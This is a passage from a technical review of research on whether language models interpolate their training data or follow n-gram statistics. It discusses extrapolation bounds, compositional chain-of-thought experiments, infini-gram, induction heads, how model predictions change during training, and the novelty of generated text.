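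(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · ‖b‖₁ < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here ‖b‖₁ is the function's roughness summed over all variables, ε is a fixed limit, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the error falls with more data. When p = ½, the error is roughly proportional to one over the number of examples. In that case, going 10% beyond the training range (ω = 1.1) requires 2.8‖b‖₁ to be below ε. Going 100% beyond it (ω = 2) requires 51‖b‖₁ to be below ε, so the function has to be about 18 times smoother.

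If the condition holds, more training data reduce the error even when every test input lies outside the training range. Adcock and colleagues observed this with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and with equations of fluid flow. Their guarantees cover polynomials and networks constructed to imitate polynomials, so these guarantees do not contradict the failure of ReLU networks on x². Neither theory applies directly to language models, whose inputs are discrete tokens. But together they refute the general claim that a fitted curve is worthless beyond its data. Its usefulness there depends on whether the model extends the curve in a way that matches the real relationship.

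### Experiments with known training data

Outsiders seldom know what data a commercial language model was trained on. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 9.5 million parameters. Its training data contained no text, only sequences of inputs x and outputs f(x), with a new function f in each sequence. At test time, the model had to infer an unfamiliar function from the examples in its prompt, which is a form of in-context learning.

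One training set contained equal parts of two kinds of linear function of 20 variables. All the variables mattered in one kind, and only two mattered in the other. Given 16 examples, the model trained on this mixture did about as well on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone, so it could identify the kind of function with almost no loss in performance. A model trained on only one kind did poorly on the other.

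Next they trained a model on straight lines and sine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. It did reasonably well when either the line or the wave dominated, but its predictions became erratic when both contributed substantially. This result is a problem for a simple version of the interpolation account. The model had not learned to add the two families of functions, so it failed on a function that is half line and half wave, even though that function lies exactly between two training functions.

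Yadlowsky and colleagues also varied how common the functions were in the training data. The frequencies of the training waves averaged 1, and at most about 100 of a billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately rare frequencies but broke down as they became extremely rare. The researchers concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability to learn. They cautioned that it is unclear how to define families of tasks, or combinations of them, in natural language.

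Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used a task closer to language. The model had to transform short strings of letters and write out each intermediate string, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. The two basic operations were rotation, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and shifting, which moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem applied two operations in a row.

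| Training problems | Test problems | Correct intermediate steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

On problems of the kinds it had trained on, the model scored 100%. On a new pair of familiar operations, it got the first step right and then followed the most similar chain from its training data. This still gave the right answer in the last row because the order of the two operations does not affect the result. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, so a model that copies the wrong chain is still correct. The 0.01% also seems to be a coincidence. Rotating and shifting the string ANAN both give NANA, so the wrong operation produces the right output. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 have this property,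 or about 0.006%.

This is good evidence for the account, which explains the particular errors as well as the failure. Other tests gave similar results. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, and tended to add or drop letters to match the length it was trained on.

The theorem that accompanies the experiments adds little. It bounds the expected loss on test problems:

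R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2B. But the loss can't exceed B, so the theorem does not predict failure. The theorem is also wrong for a model fitted to the same n examples. With Δ = 0 and a large n, it would wrongly imply that a network that has memorised random labels has almost no test loss.

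### Larger models and richer training

Small models trained from scratch on toy data may reveal little about large language models. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this objection in an expanded version of their paper. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same tasks. The pattern was similar throughout, with larger models mastering the training problems faster but failing in the same way on new ones.

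Besides size, another limitation was the narrow range of training problems. With two operations there are only four possible pairs, and the models saw at most three of them. In the first row of the table, every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The data therefore fitted both the intended rule, "apply the operation named next", and the wrong rule that the model learned, "after a shift, rotate". When Zhao and colleagues added the missing kind of problem as 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, the model quickly learned to solve it. They regard this as further evidence that models depend on the training distribution. It also suggests that the model had already learned the operations and needed very little extra data to combine them.

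Experiments with more varied training support this second reading. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models saw certain operations only in single-step problems during training. They could still use those operations accurately in chains of up to nine steps if they had learned to write out the intermediate steps. Without those steps, accuracy was poor whichever operation the researchers held back. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models generalised to new combinations when their training data included chains of thought. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Redhardt and colleagues found that more data and larger models can produce this kind of generalisation if training covers enough of the tasks.

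Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training on three- and four-number puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and around 40% of six-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts. Allowing 32 attempts is generous, but the models also produced correct arrangements of operations from entire families that the researchers had withheld from training.

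In *COGITAO* (2025), however, two large reasoning models, Gemini 3 Pro and o3, had mixed results when applying sequences of transformations to coloured grids. They did reasonably well on familiar kinds of problem and on grids of new sizes, but much worse on new combinations of transformations. Most models did better when the prompt gave a transformation its ordinary name, such as "rotate90", than when it used a code such as "t1". So networks can sometimes recombine what they have learned, but even large models do so unevenly. Their success seems to depend on how varied the training combinations are and on whether the model writes out its steps.

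### When the claim can be tested

If the learned space may be anything, the interpolation account fits every success. A defender of the account could say that the successful models were interpolating too, in a space where the new combinations lay between the old ones, but such a space always exists. Suppose a calculator that adds perfectly is given 345 + 678. If every addition problem is placed on a line according to its sum, this one lies at 1,023, halfway between training problems with sums of 1,022 and 1,024, and interpolation gives the right answer. But placing the problem on the line requires adding the numbers, so all the difficult computation can happen in constructing the space.

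The claim becomes testable if researchers choose the space and a measure of distance before they see the results. They could use the positions of inputs at a particular layer of the network. They could then check whether errors increase with distance from the training examples, and whether a program that only averages nearby examples in that space gives the same answers as the model, including the wrong ones. If the program needs positions from the last layer to match the model, most of the computation happened in earlier layers and interpolation explains little of it.

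Changing the training data is a stronger test. The account predicts that removing examples near a test problem will hurt performance much more than removing the same number of distant ones. Chollet also makes a testable claim, that a language model's success on a problem depends entirely on the problem's familiarity and not at all on its complexity. If so, a model should fail on simple problems of an unfamiliar kind and succeed on complex problems of a familiar kind. The nine-step chains count against the first half of this prediction, since each contained an operation in a role it never had in the training data.

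Some versions of the claim cannot be tested this way. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that, even with chain-of-thought reasoning, a transformer can learn only a "mirage" of certain rules for combining parts, meaning a function that agrees with the rule over a limited range and departs from it beyond that range. On this account, more data or a larger model would extend the range without producing the rule, and no finite benchmark could detect the difference. The case for the mirage therefore has to rest on the mathematical proof and its assumptions. A person with limited time and memory would also follow such a rule only up to some length.

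## How closely n-gram counts match a model's predictions

The n-gram account is easier to test than the interpolation account because it involves no learned space. Anyone who has the training text can count its n-grams, compute a prediction and compare it with the model's.

### Counting and backing off

An n-gram model estimates the probability of each possible next token using only the last n − 1 tokens. It divides the number of times the token followed that sequence by the number of times the sequence occurred. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one token of context.

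In the same toy corpus, "the tired cat slept" appears three times, "the brown dog barked" twice and "the old dog slept" once. After "dog", a bigram model gives "barked" a probability of 2/3 and "slept" 1/3. A 4-gram model uses three tokens of context. "The old dog" occurs only once, followed by "slept", so the model gives "slept" a probability of 1 and every other word 0. Its loss on the test sentence "the old dog barked" is therefore infinite. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number to every count. Adding 1 for each of the eight words in the vocabulary gives "slept" a probability of 2/9 and each of the others 1/9.

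Backoff handles contexts that never occur in the training data. In the version defined in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), the model drops the oldest token repeatedly until it reaches a context that does occur. For example, it finds no match for "the tired dog" or "tired dog" but three for "dog", so it predicts "barked", having dropped the word "tired", which pointed to "slept".

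### The longest match in a trillion tokens

Traditional n-gram models mostly stop at n = 5, because a table of counts grows almost exponentially with n. For a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, even a 5-gram table would take up 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit. Its program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the training text, and predicts the next token from the tokens that followed that run.

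It does this with a suffix array instead of a table. Their example is the string "aabaca". Number its letters from 0 to 5, write out every ending of the string, and sort the endings alphabetically:

| Ending | Starts at |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| aabaca | 0 |
| abaca | 1 |
| aca | 3 |
| baca | 2 |
| ca | 4 |

The right-hand column is the suffix array. Endings that begin with the same sequence are next to each other, so the program can count a sequence by finding the first and last endings that begin with it. The letter "a" begins the first four endings, so it occurs four times. The program finds the first and last endings by repeatedly halving the list, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. About 41 halvings are enough for 1.4 trillion tokens. If the prompt is "cba", no ending begins with the whole prompt, but one begins with "ba" and continues with "c", so the program predicts "c"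 with a probability of 1.

Liu and colleagues indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. They counted a prediction as correct if the program gave more than half of the probability to the token that came next. On human-written documents, it was correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Accuracy exceeded 75% where n was 16 or more (at least 15 matching tokens of the prompt), but the median match was only six tokens.

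No neural network was involved, so these figures describe the text itself. People repeat one another so much that a program with no grammar and no knowledge of the world can predict nearly half of the tokens they write. A language model's success on those tokens is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond matching. The program was good at finishing stock phrases and long words such as "hippopotamus", but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually depends on a fact.

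To learn something about models, Liu and colleagues mixed the two predictions:

P = λ P_infini-gram + (1 − λ) P_neural

The mixing weight λ was tuned on separate text. If a neural model already did what infini-gram does with the same text, mixing the two would gain nothing. The gain is the share of the gap between the neural model's perplexity and 1, the perplexity of a perfect predictor, that mixing closes.

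| Model | Test text | Perplexity alone | Perplexity when mixed | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILO, 1.3 billion parameters | Enron emails | 15.71 | 4.85 | 73% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | Pile | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | Pile | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |

The 73% comes from a small model that had trained only on public-domain text, so infini-gram was largely supplying data the model lacked. The GPT-J result is more informative because that model had trained on the Pile, and counts from the Pile still improved its predictions, so it had not learned all of them. Where the Llama-2 models gave the right token almost no probability, infini-gram still got more than 20% of tokens right, so the two methods don't always fail on the same tokens. Lower perplexity didn't make the mixture better at generating text, though. In preliminary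 tests, infini-gram sometimes predicted an irrelevant token, which led the rest of the text astray.

### Nguyen's rules

Nguyen used shorter contexts but many more kinds of rule. A rule keeps, drops or marginalises each of the last seven tokens, where marginalising a token means accepting any token in its place. In the toy corpus, dropping "tired" from "the tired dog" leaves "the dog", which never occurs, while marginalising it gives "the * dog", which occurs three times.

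He then measured how far each rule's distribution p was from the model's distribution q:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

The sum runs over all tokens t. The result is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose a model completes "the tired dog" with "slept" at 0.6 and "barked" at 0.4. Three of the rules compare with it as follows:

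| Rule | "slept" | "barked" | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tired * | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| the * dog | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.27 |
| the * * | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.07 |

If only the first two rules were available, "the * dog" would be the closer one, even though its top word is "barked" and the model's is "slept". So the closest rule's top token may not match the model's. Adding the third rule gives a closer match, and its top word is also "slept". A larger set of rules is more likely to include one that resembles the model's prediction.

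Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters for four epochs on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. He tested it on about 22,000 tokens from 100 held-out stories. At each token, he found the closest rule and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most probable token. The table shows this top-1 agreement for different maximum context lengths.

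| Rules | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Average distance at 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff, fixed in advance | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 0.47 |
| Closest rule that keeps an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 0.38 |
| Closest rule that keeps or drops each token | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% | 0.34 |
| Closest rule that keeps, drops or marginalises each token | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% | 0.27 |

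The 78% becomes 79% if the closest rule is defined as the one with the smallest difference on any single token. By that measure, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia agreed with the closest rule 68% of the time and with fixed backoff 44% of the time.

These rates measure agreement with the model, which predicted the actual next token of the children's stories 69.6% of the time. Sometimes a rule and the model agree on a wrong token. One story says that Roxy "loved to climb", but the model and the closest rule both predicted "play". That rule matched any sentence that starts with a single word followed by "loved to". Two tokens into the next sentence, which begins "She climbed", the rule predicted "climb" and the model predicted "would".

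### How much the choice of rule contributes

Nguyen calls the result a "descriptive approximation" because he chose each rule after seeing the model's output. His results concern the form of a prediction, which may be a simple count. He separates this from how that form is selected, which may be complex.

The fixed backoff rule, which chooses the context length without using the model's output, matches the model's predictions 56.7% of the time, 21.3 points below the best set of rules. Choosing the context length to fit the model's output adds 8.9 of those points, even though every rule involved is an ordinary n-gram rule. Including rules that drop tokens adds another 5.5 points and including rules that marginalise adds 6.9, partly because these rules capture patterns that plain n-grams miss and partly because there are more rules to choose from.

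Nguyen gives the number of distinct rules as 2, 5, 13, 34, 89, 233 and 378 for maximum context lengths from one to seven. The last figure appears to be a mistake. The method that yields the first six gives 377 rules that reach back exactly seven tokens, and adding the 233 that use shorter contexts makes 610.

Specifying one of 610 rules takes up to 9.3 bits. The model's average loss on held-out stories was 1.11 nats, or 1.6 bits per token, so the choice of rule could in principle convey far more information than is needed to identify the next token. In practice it conveys less, because many rules make the same prediction or match nothing, and no rule can predict a token that never followed its context in training. Still, the calculation shows why agreement with a rule chosen after the fact proves little by itself.

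Nguyen recognized that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 1, would always reach 100% agreement. But those rules would usually be far from the model's full distribution. If the model gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the distance to the closest rule would be 0.5. The fall in average distance from 0.47 to 0.27 is therefore better evidence that his rules capture something real than the rise in agreement is. Even at 0.27, turning the closest rule's distribution into the model's would require moving more than a quarter of the probability on average.

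He also trained five models on the same stories in different orders and compared their predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When the five models made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually fitted them well, even if the context was rare. Agreement between the models therefore helps to predict when a rule will fit, though not which one.

Nguyen thinks the leading models "go well beyond invoking N-gram rules". His example is a request for a rhyming thirty-line poem about mathematics, which requires more than literal links between the prompt and the training text. He speculates that models might apply similar rules to categories of words instead of individual tokens. That hypothesis would be harder to refute, because someone would first have to specify the categories. His counts come only from training data, so they leave out in-context learning.

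### What transformers can represent and learn

A transformer uses its context through attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that transformers with such heads can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. In their simplest construction, each of n − 1 heads attends to a different one of the last n − 1 tokens, and the network then looks up the next-token probabilities for that combination.

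Svete and Cotterell stress that the proof does not show that real models work this way. It assumes a form of attention that can ignore irrelevant positions completely, while standard models give every position at least a little weight. The construction also needs a separate number for each possible context. For a 5-gram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ numbers. Other constructions use n − 1 layers or a single head, so nobody can tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model just by checking which positions its heads attend to.

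*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies a mechanism that small transformers do learn. An induction head searches the prompt for earlier places that resemble the current one and copies what came next. The paper shows that such a head can blend full and partial matches, with weights that grow exponentially with the overlap. Suppose a prompt contains the six toy sentences followed by "the tired dog", and matches that straddle two sentences are ignored. With equal weights for all positions, "slept" wins four to two, as it did under kernel regression. If the head gives the latest token enough extra weight that each dog sentence counts more than three times as much as a cat sentence, "barked" wins.

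A blend of this kind needs no separate step to select a rule, so it suggests a way to fill the gap in Nguyen's account. But the evidence for it comes only from artificial sequences, and the head's counts come from the prompt, whereas Nguyen's rules use counts from the training data.

A transformer that can represent an n-gram model may not be able to learn it. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 strings from each, and trained transformers on the strings. In some n-gram models, the probabilities after each context were arbitrary, while in others they came from shared parameters, so similar contexts had similar continuations. The table gives the divergence between the learned and true distributions (lower is better).

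| Source of the strings | Counting, with or without smoothing | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 6, 16 symbols, arbitrary probabilities | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| n = 6, 16 symbols, shared parameters | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| n = 12, 256 symbols, shared parameters | 89.9 | 34.0 |

Transformers did much worse than counting in the first row, where only counting works. If they were essentially counting machines, they should have done well there. They did better than counting in the last row, where most contexts are too rare to count and a learner has to use what it knows about similar ones. Real language is more like the last row than the first, since "weary" and "tired" have much the same continuations. A simpler neural network that saw only the last n − 1 symbols did even better than transformers on the shared-parameter models, so the advantage over counting is not special to transformers.

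Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, found a similar advantage on TinyStories when they gave every predictor the same window of up to 32 tokens. Transformers predicted the next token better than smoothed counts or infini-gram did. Different kinds of large network reached nearly the same loss, which suggests that they were close to the best possible for that window. A model can therefore depend only on the last few tokens, as an n-gram model does, and still beat the counts, so showing that a model uses little context would not show that it works from n-gram statistics.

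### N-gram predictors inside larger models

Later work looked for a part of the model that computes n-gram predictions. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a small set of parameters that would reproduce bigram predictions when almost all the others were set to zero. They found such sets in every model they tried, up to a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model in how surprising each token was, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Removing these parameters badly damaged the full model, so it appears to depend on them while also computing much more than bigram predictions.

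Some developers now build n-gram lookup into their models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a component from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses the last few tokens to find entries in a very large table. Each entry holds a learned list of numbers instead of counts, and a weight between 0 and 1, called a gate, sets how strongly the entry affects the model.

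Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed while moving capacity between the tables and the model's experts, which are sub-networks that each run only for some tokens. The loss was lowest with about 20–25% of the spare parameters in the tables and rose again beyond that. They concluded that "memory cannot replace computation" in this setting. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the tables added 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. They attribute the larger gain in reasoning to lookup freeing the early layers from having to recognise names and set phrases.

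Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, tested what such tables contribute to a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When they set the tables to zero, the model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. This shows where a model trained with tables stores rare facts, though a model without them may store facts differently. The result fits a division of labour in which local lookup supplies much of the knowledge and the rest of the network supplies the language.

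The gate depends on the wider context as well as the n-gram. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", it was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". It also varied for the same words in different sentences. Chen and colleagues found that the model's use of its entry for "a good" was 57 times stronger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". The table returns the same entry both times, and the network computes how much weight to give it.

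## How the match with n-grams changes with training and model size

Nguyen's 78% agreement is for one small model at the end of its training. Other researchers have compared n-gram counts with models' predictions at many points during training, and found that the match rises early and then falls, most of all in the largest models. The n-gram account therefore fits a language model best while the model is still bad at its task.

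### Word frequencies come first

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four networks on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers, and the others were of an older type that reads text one token at a time. At about 200 points during training, the researchers measured how far each network's predictions were from the unigram distribution, which gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency whatever the context, and from the bigram distribution. All four networks' predictions first moved toward the unigram distribution, then away from it and toward the bigram distribution, and finally away from that too.

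Some predictions got worse during the first phase. An untrained network gives each token a probability of about 1 in 30,000. "Lollipop" is rarer than that, so as one network learned word frequencies, its predictions of "lollipop" became worse than random guessing. Frequency explained 91–94% of the variation in when the networks learned different words, but only about 1% of the variation in when children learned them. The networks learned "giraffe" and "zebra" among the last words on the list, while children start with words like "ball", "dog" and "woof".

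*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended this to 1,418 saved copies of models at various stages of training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and covered three architectures and two training sets. The correlation with n-gram probabilities peaked first for n = 1, then for n = 2, and so on up to 5. Because such different models go through the same phases, Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the phases come from the task of predicting the next word.

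N-gram counts can also predict, before training starts, some of what a model will learn. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used counts from the training text to forecast when Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters would start to favour the correct answer to a factual question. Pythia is a family of models whose developers published the training text, the Pile, and many copies of the models saved during training. In the two smaller models, the best forecast relied on single-word frequencies early in training and mostly on two- and three-word sequences by the end. Nguyen's rules could not provide this kind of advance prediction, though the result covers only small models.

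### What the 98% measures

Michaelov and colleagues' best-known figure is that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in models' predictions. For each of about 78,000 words in web sentences that were absent from the training data, they took the probability p that a model gave to the word and fitted the equation

log p = b₀ + b₁ log p₁ + b₂ log p₅ + b₃ s

Here p₁ is the word's frequency, p₅ is its 5-gram probability with backoff, and s measures how similar the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. They fitted the four b's separately for each model instance. The explained variance, R², is 1 if the equation reproduces every log-probability exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

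The same four numbers apply to all 78,000 words here, whereas Nguyen's rule could change with every token. The four numbers also fitted a separate set of words almost as well.

R² peaked between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. It peaked when plain word frequency had the most influence, so the 0.98 describes a model that has learned which words are common and makes little use of context. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, place the later peaks for bigrams and trigrams at around step 1,000 of Pythia's training, or 2 billion tokens. The full run has 143,000 steps, so even these peaks come within the first 1%.

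After its peak, R² fell sharply. It levelled off in models below about half a billion parameters and dropped most in the largest ones, though never below 0.5. If a model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, the equation would typically be wrong about a word's probability by a factor of 1.5 at an R² of 0.98, and by a factor of about 8 at an R² of 0.5.

The largest models were already outperforming the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the phase when their fit to n-grams dropped most. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models had begun to use more complex cues. The timing is only a correlation, but one would expect the opposite if the benchmark performance came from n-gram statistics.

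An R² of 0.5 is still a strong relationship, but any good predictor's probabilities will correlate with n-gram probabilities, whatever process produces them, because common words and familiar sequences really are more likely to come next. The fit also hardly changed when the researchers took their counts from text that the model had not trained on, so the equation seems to capture general regularities of English more than the particular counts in a model's training data. However, the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified, which looks like a remnant of the first phase.

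*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that finished models still contain the token frequencies after their predictions have moved away from them. In released versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia, a single direction in the model's internal space is enough to recover the frequencies closely. This direction appears within a few thousand training steps.

### Models tested on n-gram text

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested models' reliance on n-grams more directly. They generated artificial text from the Pile's n-gram counts and measured Pythia's loss on it at successive stages of training. In unigram text, each token is drawn at random according to its frequency, so the best possible predictor uses the frequencies and ignores the context, and a model that predicts ordinary English will do worse.

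The loss on unigram and bigram text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The rise shows that the models' predictions were moving away from simple statistics. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the model infers the kind of text from the prompt. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss early in training was the same throughout a passage, as it would be for a model using stored counts. Later in training, the loss fell over the course of a passage. A good match with n-gram statistics at the end of training may therefore have a different cause from one at the start, because a finished model can infer the statistics from the prompt.

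Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of the averages and correlations of numerical data. In the 0-or-1 encoding from the discussion of convex hulls, the coordinate for "brown" as the second word averages 1/3 across the six toy sentences, because "brown" is the second word in a third of them. The product of that coordinate and the one for "dog" as the third word also averages 1/3, which is the frequency of "brown dog" in those positions. The frequency of a longer n-gram is the average of a product of more coordinates.

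Image classifiers also relied on simple statistics early in training, namely the averages and pairwise correlations of pixels. When researchers altered pictures so that these statistics matched those of another category, one network assigned more than 40% of the pictures to the new category, against 10% expected by chance. The alteration had less effect later in training. Neural networks in general seem to learn simple statistics first, so we can infer little from this pattern about what language models in particular end up doing.

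### Larger models

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared fully trained models of different sizes. They took 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed with one word by at least 100 people, and ranked the continuations by 5-gram score and by model probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 for Pythia-70M and 0.44 for Pythia-2.8B, which has 40 times as many parameters. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia instead of Pythia's training data, so the size of the correlations might differ with other counts.

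One of their sentences is "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A 160-million-parameter model's third prediction for the next word was "new", which is common after "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five included "colony" and what was probably the first part of "wasp". Larger models generally matched people's answers better, and those answers had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the 5-gram scores. The correlation may be low partly because of noise, since 100 answers give only rough estimates for unusual words.

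People's eye movements during reading do follow n-gram statistics closely. Michaelov and Levy compared models with eye-tracking records of people reading, and found that the models with the most n-gram-like predictions best predicted how long readers looked at each word. They suggest that the eyes move on before the brain has fully processed the context. Readers understand more than n-grams despite this correlation, so a correlation between n-grams and a model's output is not enough to show that the model understands only n-grams.

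A defender of the n-gram account could still argue that larger models fit 5-grams less well because they rely on longer sequences, since Michaelov and colleagues did not test beyond n = 5. They did find that 5-grams had more influence in larger models and single-word frequencies had less. If longer sequences explained what 5-grams do not, the output of large models should consist mostly of long sequences from the training text. Other researchers have checked whether it does.

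### Patterns copied from the prompt

Counts of training-text sequences of any length also leave out what a model picks up from its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how induction heads use the prompt by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

A head in a layer before the induction head adds to each position a record of the previous token. The induction head then attends to a position whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability of the token at that position. When a passage from *Harry Potter* has already mentioned "Dursley" several times, the model can use this mechanism to complete the name. The mechanism can also lead to wrong predictions. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

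Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. The training text will almost never contain even four of these tokens in the same order, so its n-gram counts don't help predict the copy, but the heads predict it from the first sequence. They write that the heads are "*not* memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics".

Induction heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the advantage of a longer context grew sharply over the same period. The loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th before this period, and about 0.4 lower afterwards. Models with a single layer, which cannot carry out the two steps, showed no such jump, but it appeared when the researchers altered them so that each head could also see the preceding token.

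In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of a longer context. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar dependence on induction heads in a small two-layer model. Blocking the first layer's direct effect on the output, while leaving the induction heads intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning. Something else that developed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the in-context learning.

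A defender of the n-gram account could add counts from the prompt to counts from the training text. The account would stay simple, since copying what followed the same tokens earlier in the prompt barely counts as reasoning. But the defender would have to drop the claim that a model's output depends on which sequences were common in training, because the copying rule works for any tokens, including combinations that nobody has ever written.

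### How often models repeat their training text

Researchers can also check a model's output for n-grams that occur in its training data. Suppose a model trained on the six toy sentences writes "the tired dog slept". Two of the three bigrams, "the tired" and "dog slept", are in the training set, while "tired dog" and both trigrams are novel. The share of novel n-grams always rises with n, so it is only informative when compared with the share in new text written by people.

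Two studies compared the novelty of models' n-grams with that of people's, and their results seem to conflict. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found that models' short n-grams were less novel than people's and their long ones more novel. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, found the reverse, with the switch at a length of about four tokens.

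| | McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | Merrill and colleagues, Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 103 million words | 334 billion tokens |
| Choice of next token | From the 40 most probable | From all tokens |
| Human text for comparison | Held out from the same collection | Written after the collection ended |
| Novel bigrams, model and human | 2–3% and 6% | 8% and 5% |
| Long n-grams | Model more novel above six words | 93% of the model's 10-grams novel, 98% of the human ones |

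The disagreement about long n-grams probably comes mostly from the human text used for comparison. Merrill and colleagues also compared Pythia with held-out text from the Pile itself, and the model's text was more novel at every length. But a quarter of the held-out documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full, so duplicates made the human writing look less original than it was. McCoy and colleagues' comparison may have had the same problem, because their Wikipedia collection has 159 articles about different years of one rowing race, with many sentences in common. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. In held-out web text, 2.7% of the 13-token sequences also occurred in a sample of the training data, compared with 0.4–1.4% in text from models that write one token at a time.

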